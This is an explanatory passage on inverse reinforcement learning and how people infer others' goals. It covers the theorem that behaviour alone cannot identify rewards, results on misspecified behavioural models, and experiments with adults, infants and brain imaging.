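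Any reward function is compatible with any policy. For any policy *π* and reward function *R*, let *p* be the planner that returns *π* whatever reward function it is given. Then *p(R) = π*.

This matters because some alternatives to a sensible explanation are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to Dana's walk past the near café to the far one.

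| Planner | Rewards | Dana, on this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with some mistakes | Good coffee is worth a walk | Wants the far café's coffee |
| Indifferent: returns the same policy for any rewards | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and walks there anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Wants to take each step for its own sake |
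| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Hates each step, and always does what she hates most |

All four explanations predict the same walk, and the same behaviour during roadworks, on holiday or in a lottery, because the policy already covers every situation. Observing more environments therefore does not help, although it did when the observer knew how Dana plans.

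Ruth avoided this problem in the café calculation by assuming, before she had seen Dana do anything, that *β* is positive. Dana chooses the far café with a probability of 0.88 if it is better for her by 2 and *β* = 1, but also if it is worse for her by 2 and *β* = −1. Ruth's assumption rules out the second possibility.

A helper who acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Regret is the difference between the reward a person gets from a policy and the reward she would get from the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy *π* the helper follows, there is some reward function for which

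*regret of π ≥ ½ × the worst regret possible for any policy and any rewards*

Suppose Ruth has to choose one of two cafés for Dana, and Dana could value each at anything from −1 to 1. Ruth's worst possible regret is 2, which occurs if she picks a café worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits her expected regret to 1, half of the worst case. Without an assumption about Dana's rationality, Ruth can't guarantee a lower expected regret, whatever she has seen Dana do.

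### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument starts from the fact that applying the planner to the rewards in any compatible pair produces the policy in one easy step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair takes only a little code to build from the policy. The indifferent pair, for example, needs only a planner that returns the policy whatever its input, and a reward of zero. The degenerate pairs must therefore be among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. Simplicity also barely distinguishes what a person wants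 from what she most wants to avoid, because it takes only two minus signs to turn a sensible pair into its opposite, in which she wants the reverse and plans as badly as possible to get it.

They also conjecture, with examples but no proof, that a sensible explanation is far from the simplest. It has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such differences. It would also depend on who was judging. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing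 an argument.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Dana's behaviour is the single character "0" and every other explanation is extremely long. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which building the degenerate pairs from any other pair adds at most a constant *c* to the length. They leave how small *c* must be to intuition.

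That constant matters because, in the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. Two explanations can differ in length by only twenty bits, less than three characters of text, and the longer one will be about a million times less likely. A preference for simplicity could still pick out the sensible explanation if it were the shortest of all, so the argument depends heavily on the conjecture that it is much longer. The case of opposite rewards is stronger, because any small difference in length between a pair and its opposite depends on whether the language has a shorter expression for maximising or for minimising, and that is no evidence about Dana.

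Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair still scores well when the measure includes running time as well as length. Limiting only the complexity of the rewards does not exclude this pair, since its rewards are all zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner does not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and rewards to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other bad pairs would meet this requirement.

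All the pairs in the table predict Dana's behaviour perfectly, so an observer who only needs to know where she will go next can use any of them. But a machine that has to do something for Dana needs the right one.

### What people assume about each other

The same theorem applies to people, yet they constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rewards or rationality that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that no one could learn from observing behaviour alone. An example of these "normative assumptions" is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

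The idea fits the studies of one-year-olds, whose expectation of efficient movement already rules out the anti-greedy pair. But agreement between people shows only that they share an assumption, and they could all be wrong about someone unusual. Americans and Indians also differ in how they explain behaviour, which suggests that people share only some of these assumptions.

Evidence about how a person thinks might help distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging them from his confidence. Both explanations predict that she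 calls, although their rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the programmer would have to trust that a variable called "cards" stood for cards, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a behavioural model, such as Boltzmann rationality, and accept that it is only roughly right. A model that differs from how the actor behaves is misspecified. Skalse and Abate consider misspecification unavoidable outside very narrow settings, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate inferred rewards.

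In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate called a model robust to a particular error if the observer is still certain to infer rewards equivalent to the true ones. They found that the assumption that the actor is always optimal is not robust to any error, whereas Boltzmann rationality is robust to some. Even if the actor does not follow the exponential rule, the observer will infer rewards with the right optimal policies, as long as the actor takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. This covers many kinds of carelessness, but not an actor who usually makes the same mistake.

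If the observer also needs to rank all other policies correctly, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about *β*. Once Ruth knows Dana's whole policy, a wrong *β* only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example, *β* affected how much Ruth could learn about Dana's goal because she saw only a single step.

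An error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities is more serious. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any such error removes the guarantee of inferring exactly the right optimal policies, but they presumed that a small error would still lead to similar ones. They examined this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

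They first worked out exactly which errors a model such as Boltzmann rationality tolerates. It tolerates an error only if the actor's real behaviour is always what the model would predict for some slightly different rewards. If Dana always behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person who likes coffee a little more than she does, Ruth's conclusions will be only a little wrong. Ruth has no such guarantee if Dana's behaviour departs from the model in any other way.

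They then proved that any error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred rewards at least 0.5 away from the true ones, a distance they describe as very large.

In the two-place example, a small error about Dana's discount factor can lead Ruth to reject Dana's true rewards. With *Φ* = 200 in the café instead of 30, Dana gets 179 for walking there, −18 for each hour she stays and −201 for walking home. Going to the café is worth 17 to her at *γ* = 0.9 but −3 at *γ* = 0.91, where she stays at home. Suppose these are her true rewards and her discount factor is 0.91. Ruth sees her stay at home, assumes that her discount factor is 0.9, and calculates that someone with those rewards would go out. She therefore rejects them and chooses others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) similarly concludes that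 if an observer assumes the wrong discount factors for a group of actors who differ in them, the rewards that fit may not include the true ones. With enough different actors, however, only a small set of discount factors fits everyone's behaviour, so the observer can estimate them too.

Small errors in the observed policy can have the same effect. Suppose Dana prefers one café to another by 0.01. With *β* = 1, she chooses it 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference, she would choose it 49.75% of the time. These preferences are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. They proved that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality, a small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards.

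Both examples also show why these results may overstate the practical danger. Few people would love a walk ten times as much as they disliked an hour in the café. If Ruth gets Dana's slight preference backwards, Dana loses only 0.01, even though the measured error is the largest possible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of the worst cases, if the true rewards stay within the limits. Their proof that large errors are possible does not establish how common they are.

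### Newer results with different assumptions

Most of this work assumes exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. In studies, people's choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before buying, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

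Her behaviour depends on how she handles this change of mind. If she sticks to her original plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't foresee the change, she buys it and never goes. If she does foresee it, she doesn't buy the membership. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to explain an unused membership as a random mistake, or conclude that she enjoys buying memberships.

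Even when the correct discount function is known, behaviour can leave the reward function ambiguous. Skalse and Abate proved that, in nearly every environment, each reward function has an alternative that would produce exactly the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. A machine designed to help the gym member do what would be best for her by the steadier standard of exponential discounting could not work out what that was just by watching her. The proof assumes unlimited data and tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps.

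Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from several people who pursue the same rewards but behave suboptimally in different ways. The observer sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps only the rewards for which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that, if the people's behaviour covers enough of the environment, the set can shrink to rewards for which the best policy under the people's actual rewards is optimal or nearly optimal, even if nobody comes close to following that policy.

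One experiment tested reward inference on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. Each simulated person knew about only one portal. The shortfall was how far the truly optimal behaviour fell below the best possible behaviour when both were scored by the inferred rewards, so a perfect result would be 0. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats what people often do as what they want. If nineteen people walk past a portal they don't know about, the method infers that people prefer to walk past portals.

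The method needs valid limits on how badly each person performs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer cannot infer these limits from behaviour alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer who does not know them should start with loose limits and tighten them gradually. A reward function that values everything equally also fits any behaviour, so Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining reward functions by comparing people's behaviour with a baseline that they assume is much worse. Both steps rely on normative assumptions, but a limit on someone's mistakes is a weaker assumption than a full model of how she makes them.

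Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments when the number of demonstrations is limited. Their method first tries every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They proved that, once every environment has been tried, the loss from acting on the inferred rewards falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available. If a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, some loss there may never go away.

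In a test with 100 mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start achieved the same result with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered these mazes at random, which showed that no square it could reach was worth more than any other.

Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with a limit on the size of the weights. If the expert falls short of this, their guarantee still holds, but with an added loss proportional to the shortfall. Skalse and Abate found no guarantee even for tiny errors. The two results are compatible because Villin and colleagues measure how much reward the actor would lose, so getting a preference of 0.01 backwards counts as a small error, and because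 their limit on the weights excludes arbitrarily large rewards. Their guarantee is useful for an expert who makes small mistakes, but much weaker for a person whose habits lose her a lot of reward.

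## Experiments with adults, infants and brain imaging

People cannot infer what someone wants from behaviour alone, so they must also make assumptions. To find out which ones, psychologists show people short scenes, ask what the actor wants or believes, and compare the answers with the predictions of a planning model run backwards and of simpler rules that do not involve mental states. The most useful scenes are those where these predictions differ, because when they are the same, agreement with the planning model is only weak evidence for it.

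### Goals in a maze

In 2009, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people at MIT animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three goals, marked A, B and C. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. A wall extended up from the bottom edge of the grid, sometimes with a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

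The experimenters compared these ratings with three planning models and one simple rule:

- Fixed goal: the dot has one goal throughout, so any detour is an error.
- Changing goal: the dot occasionally switches to another goal.
- Subgoal: the dot may visit one other place on the way.
- Last move: the dot is probably heading for whichever goal it has just moved towards, whatever it did earlier.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete routes to a single goal and predicted which of two routes the same dot would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. A more flexible model can fit people's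 answers without explaining them, so the experimenters used cross-validation, which tests a model on answers not used to set its parameters.

| Model | Present goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule predicted participants' judgments of the dot's present goal almost as well as the best planning model, because in most animations the dot's latest step pointed to the same goal as its whole path. The predictions differed when the wall had a gap. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, so a dot heading for B would have had a shorter path through the gap. When the dot went round the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a moment when its last few steps fitted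 both goals equally well. The last-move rule predicted about equal ratings because it doesn't account for a shortcut the dot could have used earlier.

If the dot then turned towards B, participants quickly switched to B. The changing-goal model did the same, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier path.

In the third experiment, participants expected the dot to repeat a detour if it had made the same detour from several starting points and no wall explained it. If Dana passes the same bakery on her way to the café from home, from work and from the station, Ruth can infer that Dana wants to stop there. The fixed-goal model always predicted the shortest route. In the changing-goal model, the detour was a change of goal, so the model predicted more such changes at arbitrary places.

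No single model matched people's answers best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues found that, in each experiment, the kind of goal that best matched people's answers also best explained the dots' paths. They suggest that participants inferred both what kind of goals the dots had and which goal each dot was pursuing. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can respond to a poor fit by trying another kind of goal.

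The best-fitting value of *β*, the reliability parameter, also varied. It was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues offer reasons for this. For example, participants in the second experiment read that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the paths in the third were less erratic. But nobody separately measured how rational participants thought the dots were, so the fits show only that some value of *β* works for each set of answers.

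### Desires and beliefs together

The dots in the maze experiments represented agents who could see everything. In 2017, Baker and colleagues studied beliefs as well, by showing people scenes in which a student leaves the office to get lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

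Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. A rule that limits the possible goals to things the actor moves towards could not give this answer, because the Mexican truck was not in the scene.

Sixteen people rated 73 such scenes, judging how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed was in the far spot. In the full model, the student updates beliefs after seeing something new and plans accordingly, with a small penalty for each step. Baker and colleagues also tested a true-belief model, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, and a no-cost model, in which steps carry no penalty. A third alternative, the motion rule, predicted ratings directly from the student's movements, using ten adjustable weights and no mental states.

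A second experiment asked people to infer facts about the world from someone's behaviour. The 176 participants, recruited online, saw someone looking for lunch among three carts. Participants knew which cart the person liked best, second best and least, and that either of the first two might be closed, but they could not see where the carts were. When the person looked at the north spot, went on to look at the west spot, and returned to eat at the north one, participants concluded that the favourite cart was in the west and closed, and the second favourite was in the north.

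| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion rule | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model matched judgements about desires better than judgements about beliefs. Based on the squared correlations, it accounted for about 83% of the variation in average desire ratings and 61% of the variation in average belief ratings. Leaving out the effort of walking also made its predictions about beliefs worse. If walking takes no effort, a student might go behind the building for no particular reason, so the walk gives little evidence of what the student expected to find there.

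The 73 scenes were closer to seven tests of the model's account of desires than to 73. They fell into seven types, depending on how many trucks were present and where the student went. Within each type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no relation to the variation that remained, with a correlation of 0.07. Small changes in the layout affected belief ratings more, and the model captured part of this variation, with a correlation of 0.28.

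The motion rule did as well as the full model on beliefs, but its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. It therefore distinguished little more than two kinds of scene, and a correlation can be high even if a model misses finer differences. The cart task provides stronger evidence that people consider what someone has seen and believes, because the motion rule's correlation there was only 0.61, even with 48 adjustable weights.

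Baker and colleagues also left five scenes out of the first analysis because the student's path did not fit the assumption of a rational actor. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people explain behaviour that seems irrational.

People can also infer mental states from what someone leaves behind. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give the example of a chewed pencil, which suggests that its owner was anxious. Their model first reconstructs what the person did, then infers the mental state behind it. It matched participants' judgements better than a simple rule based on cues. A planning model can handle such cases because it predicts both an action and the traces it would leave.

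### What a good fit says about how people think

A Bayesian model can give the same answers as a person without working in the same way. Researchers often distinguish computational-level theories, which specify the problem the mind solves and the answer it should reach, from algorithmic ones, which describe the steps. In 2017, Baker and colleagues claimed only to offer a computational-level theory. They did not suggest that people consider every combination of beliefs and desires at each moment.

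They also describe a shortcut for the food-truck scenes. An observer could start by treating all the student's possible beliefs as equally likely, infer the student's desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to work out what the student believed at the start. This takes less work than considering every combination of beliefs and desires at once. It would help explain how Ruth can work out in a moment what takes some algorithms hours.

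Average ratings could hide an even larger difference. Suppose 16 people are each certain of the dot's goal, and ten say A while six say B. The average probability for A is 63%, although nobody in the group is 63% sure. This average could match a Bayesian model even if every participant followed a crude rule, as long as their rules differed. To check for this, researchers would have to test whether the model predicts how one person's ratings change from scene to scene.

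The experiments also gave participants much of the information they needed. The goals were labeled, the instructions said that the aliens were intelligent, and the lunch scenes showed which areas the student could see. At the café, Ruth had to think of the second branch herself. A model that chooses well from a given list of explanations does not explain how people come up with the list.

Simple mazes may also suit the model unusually well. Baker and colleagues suggest that people have evolved to move efficiently through space and to expect others to do the same. In a maze, approximate rationality is a good description both of how people act and of what observers expect. Observers might make the same assumption where it is wrong, for example when someone is choosing a pension, and a study of mazes could not reveal this error.

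### The naive utility calculus

Jara-Ettinger and others have proposed that people understand each other's actions by weighing rewards against costs, an idea they call the naive utility calculus. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, by Liu, Ullman and colleagues, gives its basic equation:

*U(A,S) = R(S) − C(A)*

*R(S)* is the reward of reaching the goal state *S*, *C(A)* is the cost of the action *A*, and *U* is the utility of doing *A* to reach *S*. The proposal assumes that people act to get as much utility as they can, that the observer can infer rewards and costs separately, and that the cost depends on both the person and the situation.

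The last assumption means that the same action can be evidence of different desires. In the earlier example, Dana walked past a near café to a far one, and the extra walk cost 2. Ignoring what Dana believed, Ruth gave a 59% probability to the strongest preference for the far café. If Dana had sprained an ankle and the extra walk cost 4, the same choice would raise that probability to 78%, because people who liked the far café less would seldom walk so far in pain. An observer who counted only how often Dana chose each café would miss this difference.

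The no-cost model failed in the food-truck experiments, which is evidence that adults take costs into account. Children seem to do so too. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), people attribute beliefs and desires to others by the age of five, assuming that others have planned their actions to maximize utility. Adults and five-year-olds have had years to learn about effort from their own experience and from conversation. Infants who cannot yet walk or talk have had much less of both, so they offer a better test of whether this reasoning develops early.

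### Ten-month-olds and the price of a goal

Infants cannot rate probabilities, so experimenters often measure looking time. They show an infant a series of events, followed by two outcomes, and record how long the infant looks at each. If infants on average look longer at one outcome, they can tell the two apart. When the outcomes differ only in whether they fit what the infant has just seen, researchers usually interpret longer looking as surprise. Looking time does not show what the infant was thinking, and an infant may also look longer at something for other reasons, such as its colour or movement.

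In 2017, Liu and colleagues used this method to test whether ten-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from how hard they work for it. The 24 infants in the first experiment watched an animated character that could jump over barriers to reach two other characters. It jumped over a low barrier to reach one of them but refused to jump over a medium one. It jumped over the medium barrier to reach the other but refused to jump over a high one.

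The character reached each target and turned back from each target equally often, so an infant could not identify the favourite by counting these outcomes. In the planning explanation, if the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the first target must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the second between 2 and 3. The character should therefore prefer the second target.

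In the test, the character stood between the targets on flat ground, so both were equally easy to reach. The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it went to the target it had worked less for, and 21.8 seconds when it went to the other one. They seemed to expect it to choose the target it had worked harder for.

With the barriers, the jump that took more effort was also longer, higher and faster, so the infants might have been responding to one of these features instead. Liu and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments. In one, 24 infants saw the character climb ramps of different steepness, which controlled for the distance and speed of travel. In the other, 32 infants saw it jump across gaps of different widths, with every jump the same height and duration. Before the jumps, a ball rolled off the edge of each gap and shattered, to show the danger.

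| Experiment | Infants | Seconds looking at the choice of the low-effort target | Seconds looking at the choice of the high-effort target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 |

The infants looked longer at the same kind of choice in all three experiments, although no single physical feature distinguished hard actions from easy ones throughout. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants have an abstract idea of cost, something like effort or work. In a comparison of computational models, a model that combined abstract costs and rewards could account for these results together with those of several earlier studies, while models that used only costs, only rewards, or particular physical cues could not.

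The average difference in looking time across the 80 infants was about five seconds, but individual looking times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 14 seconds, so the average would be a poor guide to what any one infant expected. Liu and colleagues did not predict the direction of the difference before the first experiment, but they did before the other two and found what they had predicted. The results show only that infants can rank the targets by their value to the character, not that infants represent how much more the character values one than the other, as the equation does.

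Liu and colleagues also leave open whether infants judge an action's cost by how tiring it feels or by how much force it takes to move a body. They did not test whether infants count mental effort or risk as a cost.

The character could see the barriers and targets, so infants had to infer its purpose but did not have to consider a mistaken belief. Liu (2021) notes that infants in their first year understand something about other people's goals and perceptions and the costs of their actions. Liu described it as a key open question whether infants combine this knowledge in one coherent theory. They could have several separate abilities that only later combine into the kind of model that fits adult judgements.

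### Learning from someone with different tastes

If Ruth hates bitter coffee and knows that Dana loves it, she can infer that Dana's favourite café probably serves bitter coffee and go somewhere else. If she only imitated Dana, she would end up with a drink she dislikes.

Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, used the same idea to separate inference from imitation. They scanned participants' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The analysis covered 43 participants. Participants learned the food preferences of two other players, one whose tastes were similar to their own and one whose tastes were very different. The players were computer programs, but participants believed they were watching real people.

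The participants then watched each player choose between slot machines. The three machines gave out the same three foods, but with different probabilities. Participants never saw which food came out. In each of the two sessions, they watched 100 choices and made 50 of their own, knowing that they might have to eat what they won.

When the player had different tastes, participants still chose their own best machine about as often as when the player had similar tastes, but they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. If they had simply reversed the player's choices, their choices of the best machine should have fallen by as much as their choices of the worst one rose.

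Collette and colleagues compared several models of how participants made these choices. The main imitation model learned which machines the player tended to choose and could reverse that order of preference for a participant with different tastes. Another imitation model also learned from the machines the player passed over. A third model learned the player's ranking of the machines without using information about the food. The inverse RL model used the player's known tastes to infer which foods each machine gave out, then applied the participant's own tastes. It fitted the choices best, both overall and for almost every participant.

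The inverse RL model outperformed the main imitation model mostly in predicting choices of the middle machine. Both models predicted choices of the best and worst machines reasonably well, but people differed in how much they liked their second-choice food, and only the inverse RL model could easily allow for this. Collette and colleagues acknowledge that the model's parameters, which are meant to control how beliefs change, can also capture differences in taste. Part of the better fit may therefore come from measuring participants' tastes more accurately, and to that extent it is weaker evidence about how they learned from the other player.

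Even in this experiment, which favoured inverse RL, the winning model only roughly approximated the full Bayesian calculation. The full calculation would have required the observer to consider every sequence of foods the player might have received, which Collette and colleagues found impossible to compute in practice. They used a simple update instead. When the player chose a machine, the model raised its estimate of the chance that the machine gave the player's favourite food, and lowered its estimate for the rejected machine.

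The participants' problem also differed from the one Ruth usually faces, because they already knew what the player liked and had to find out what the machines did. Most IRL methods start with a known environment and infer what the actor wants, so Collette and colleagues call their task a variation of IRL. The results show that people can use someone's desires to explain behaviour, but the task does not test whether they can infer those desires from the same choices.

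### What the scanner adds

For each choice, Collette and colleagues used the model to calculate how valuable the chosen machine should be to the player. They looked for brain regions where activity rose and fell with this value, and found one in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. Its activity tracked how much the player should value the machine, even when the participant's own tastes were the reverse. They found no region that tracked what the observed choice was worth to the participant. Participants with a stronger signal for the player with different tastes tended to make better choices in the game, with a correlation of 0.39.

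Activity in other regions tracked how much the model changed its estimates after each choice. These included the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain, the dorsal striatum, deep inside it, and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to plan actions. Langley and colleagues list the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction among the regions active in many theory-of-mind tasks.

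This makes it more plausible that the participants were thinking about the other player's tastes. But a brain region's activity can track a quantity that the region does not calculate. Collette and colleagues note that their measure of changing estimates is also related to changes in the machines' value, which the brain tracks in non-social tasks too. A scan can support one model over another, but researchers cannot identify the brain's algorithm directly from it.

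### Switching between copying and inferring

Copying someone's actions is often easier than inferring their goal, and sometimes it works just as well. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) studied how people choose between imitation (repeating someone's recent actions) and emulation (inferring their goal and acting on it).

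Participants again watched someone play slot machines, but this time they could see how likely each machine was to give a green, red or blue token. One colour was valuable at a time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. Only the other player knew which colour it was. Participants watched on two thirds of the trials and played for themselves on the rest.

On each trial, one of the three machines was out of use, which let researchers tell the strategies apart. Suppose the other player picks the left machine because it has more green than the other working machine. On the next trial, a machine with even more green is available. A participant who imitates will choose the left machine again, while one who has inferred that green is valuable will choose the one with more green.

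Charpentier and colleagues fitted their models to 30 people, then registered their methods before repeating the study with another 30. The best model combined both strategies and gave more weight to whichever was making more reliable predictions. The table shows how often each type of model correctly predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to set its parameters. With two working machines, guessing would be right half the time.

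| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Switching between them | 76.5% | 74.9% |

Imitation alone predicted people's choices slightly better than emulation alone, so inferring goals was far from the whole explanation. A later analysis tested a model that combined emulation with copying only the other player's last action. This model did at least as well as the best model in the table, with 76.5% and 76.2%.

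The balance depended on the situation. When the valuable colour changed often and each machine gave mostly one colour, recent actions were a poor guide but the goal was easy to infer. The model's average weight on emulation was then 0.60 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. When the valuable colour rarely changed and the machines gave more mixed results, the weight fell to 0.47 and 0.43. These shifts are modest, and both strategies influenced behaviour in every condition.

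Many of the brain signals linked to emulation appeared in both groups. Activity in the left temporoparietal junction and part of the right frontal lobe tracked the reliability of emulation. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the pre-supplementary motor area and the dorsal striatum correlated with changes in the inferred value of the tokens. The signals that Charpentier and colleagues linked to the reliability of imitation in the first group did not appear in the second. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), likewise presents the main finding as a mechanism for switching between imitation and emulation.

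These findings only partly overlap with those of the slot-machine study by Collette and colleagues. In both studies, the pre-supplementary motor area and dorsal striatum responded when someone else's choice changed the model's inferences. But the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the other player's choice in one study and changes in inferred token values in the other. The findings therefore match most consistently in regions that also take part in ordinary learning and choice, which is weak support for a brain region dedicated to IRL.

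Other experiments favour a simpler account. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020) compared an inverse RL explanation of imitation with two simpler ones. One of the simpler ones explained imitation best. In it, seeing another person choose an option makes the observer value that option more, as if the choice were a small reward. An observer who learns like this needs no model of what the other person wants. The participants saw only which option the other person chose, not the movement, so the result might differ when people watch each other act.

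These findings are compatible if people use the easiest method that works. In the study by Collette and colleagues, copying a player with opposite tastes would have led participants to unpleasant food, so they had good reason to infer what the machines contained. When the other person wants the same thing, copying is often enough. An experiment that makes imitation fail can show that people are capable of inference, but not how often they use it in everyday life.

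### Plans and habits

In all the planning models above, the actor chooses each action for its expected outcome, apart from some random error. But people also act out of habit. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out that a theory of mind that included only rational planners would be "startlingly incomplete". In a series of studies, they found that people's judgements about others are sensitive to factors that affect whether someone acts from habit or a plan.

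An observer can mistake a habit for a desire. Suppose Dana has agreed to meet Ruth at a café on the right of a junction, but turns left, towards the office. Ruth had been 90% sure that Dana wanted to come. If Ruth assumes that Dana always plans, and that a planner takes the turning that leads where she wants to go 88% of the time, her confidence falls to 55%. But Dana turns left here every working day. If Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana turned out of habit, regardless of what she wanted, her confidence falls only to 84%.

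Changing *β* would not have the same effect as a habit, because a lower *β* makes all of Dana's choices less reliable, including those in places she has never visited. A habit makes one particular mistake more likely in a familiar place, and Ruth can predict which mistake it will be. An observer needs to know something about Dana's past to allow for a habit, because it depends on what she has done before as well as on what she wants now.

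Gershman and colleagues' findings therefore count against a simple version of the proposal, in which people understand each other only as slightly unreliable planners. The findings fit a broader version, in which the observer inverts a model that contains both plans and habits. The broader version is harder to test, because a researcher can explain an unexpected action by either a different desire or a different habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the reward while leaving the habit in place, then ask people what the actor will do next.

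## Studies of behaviour shaped by other people

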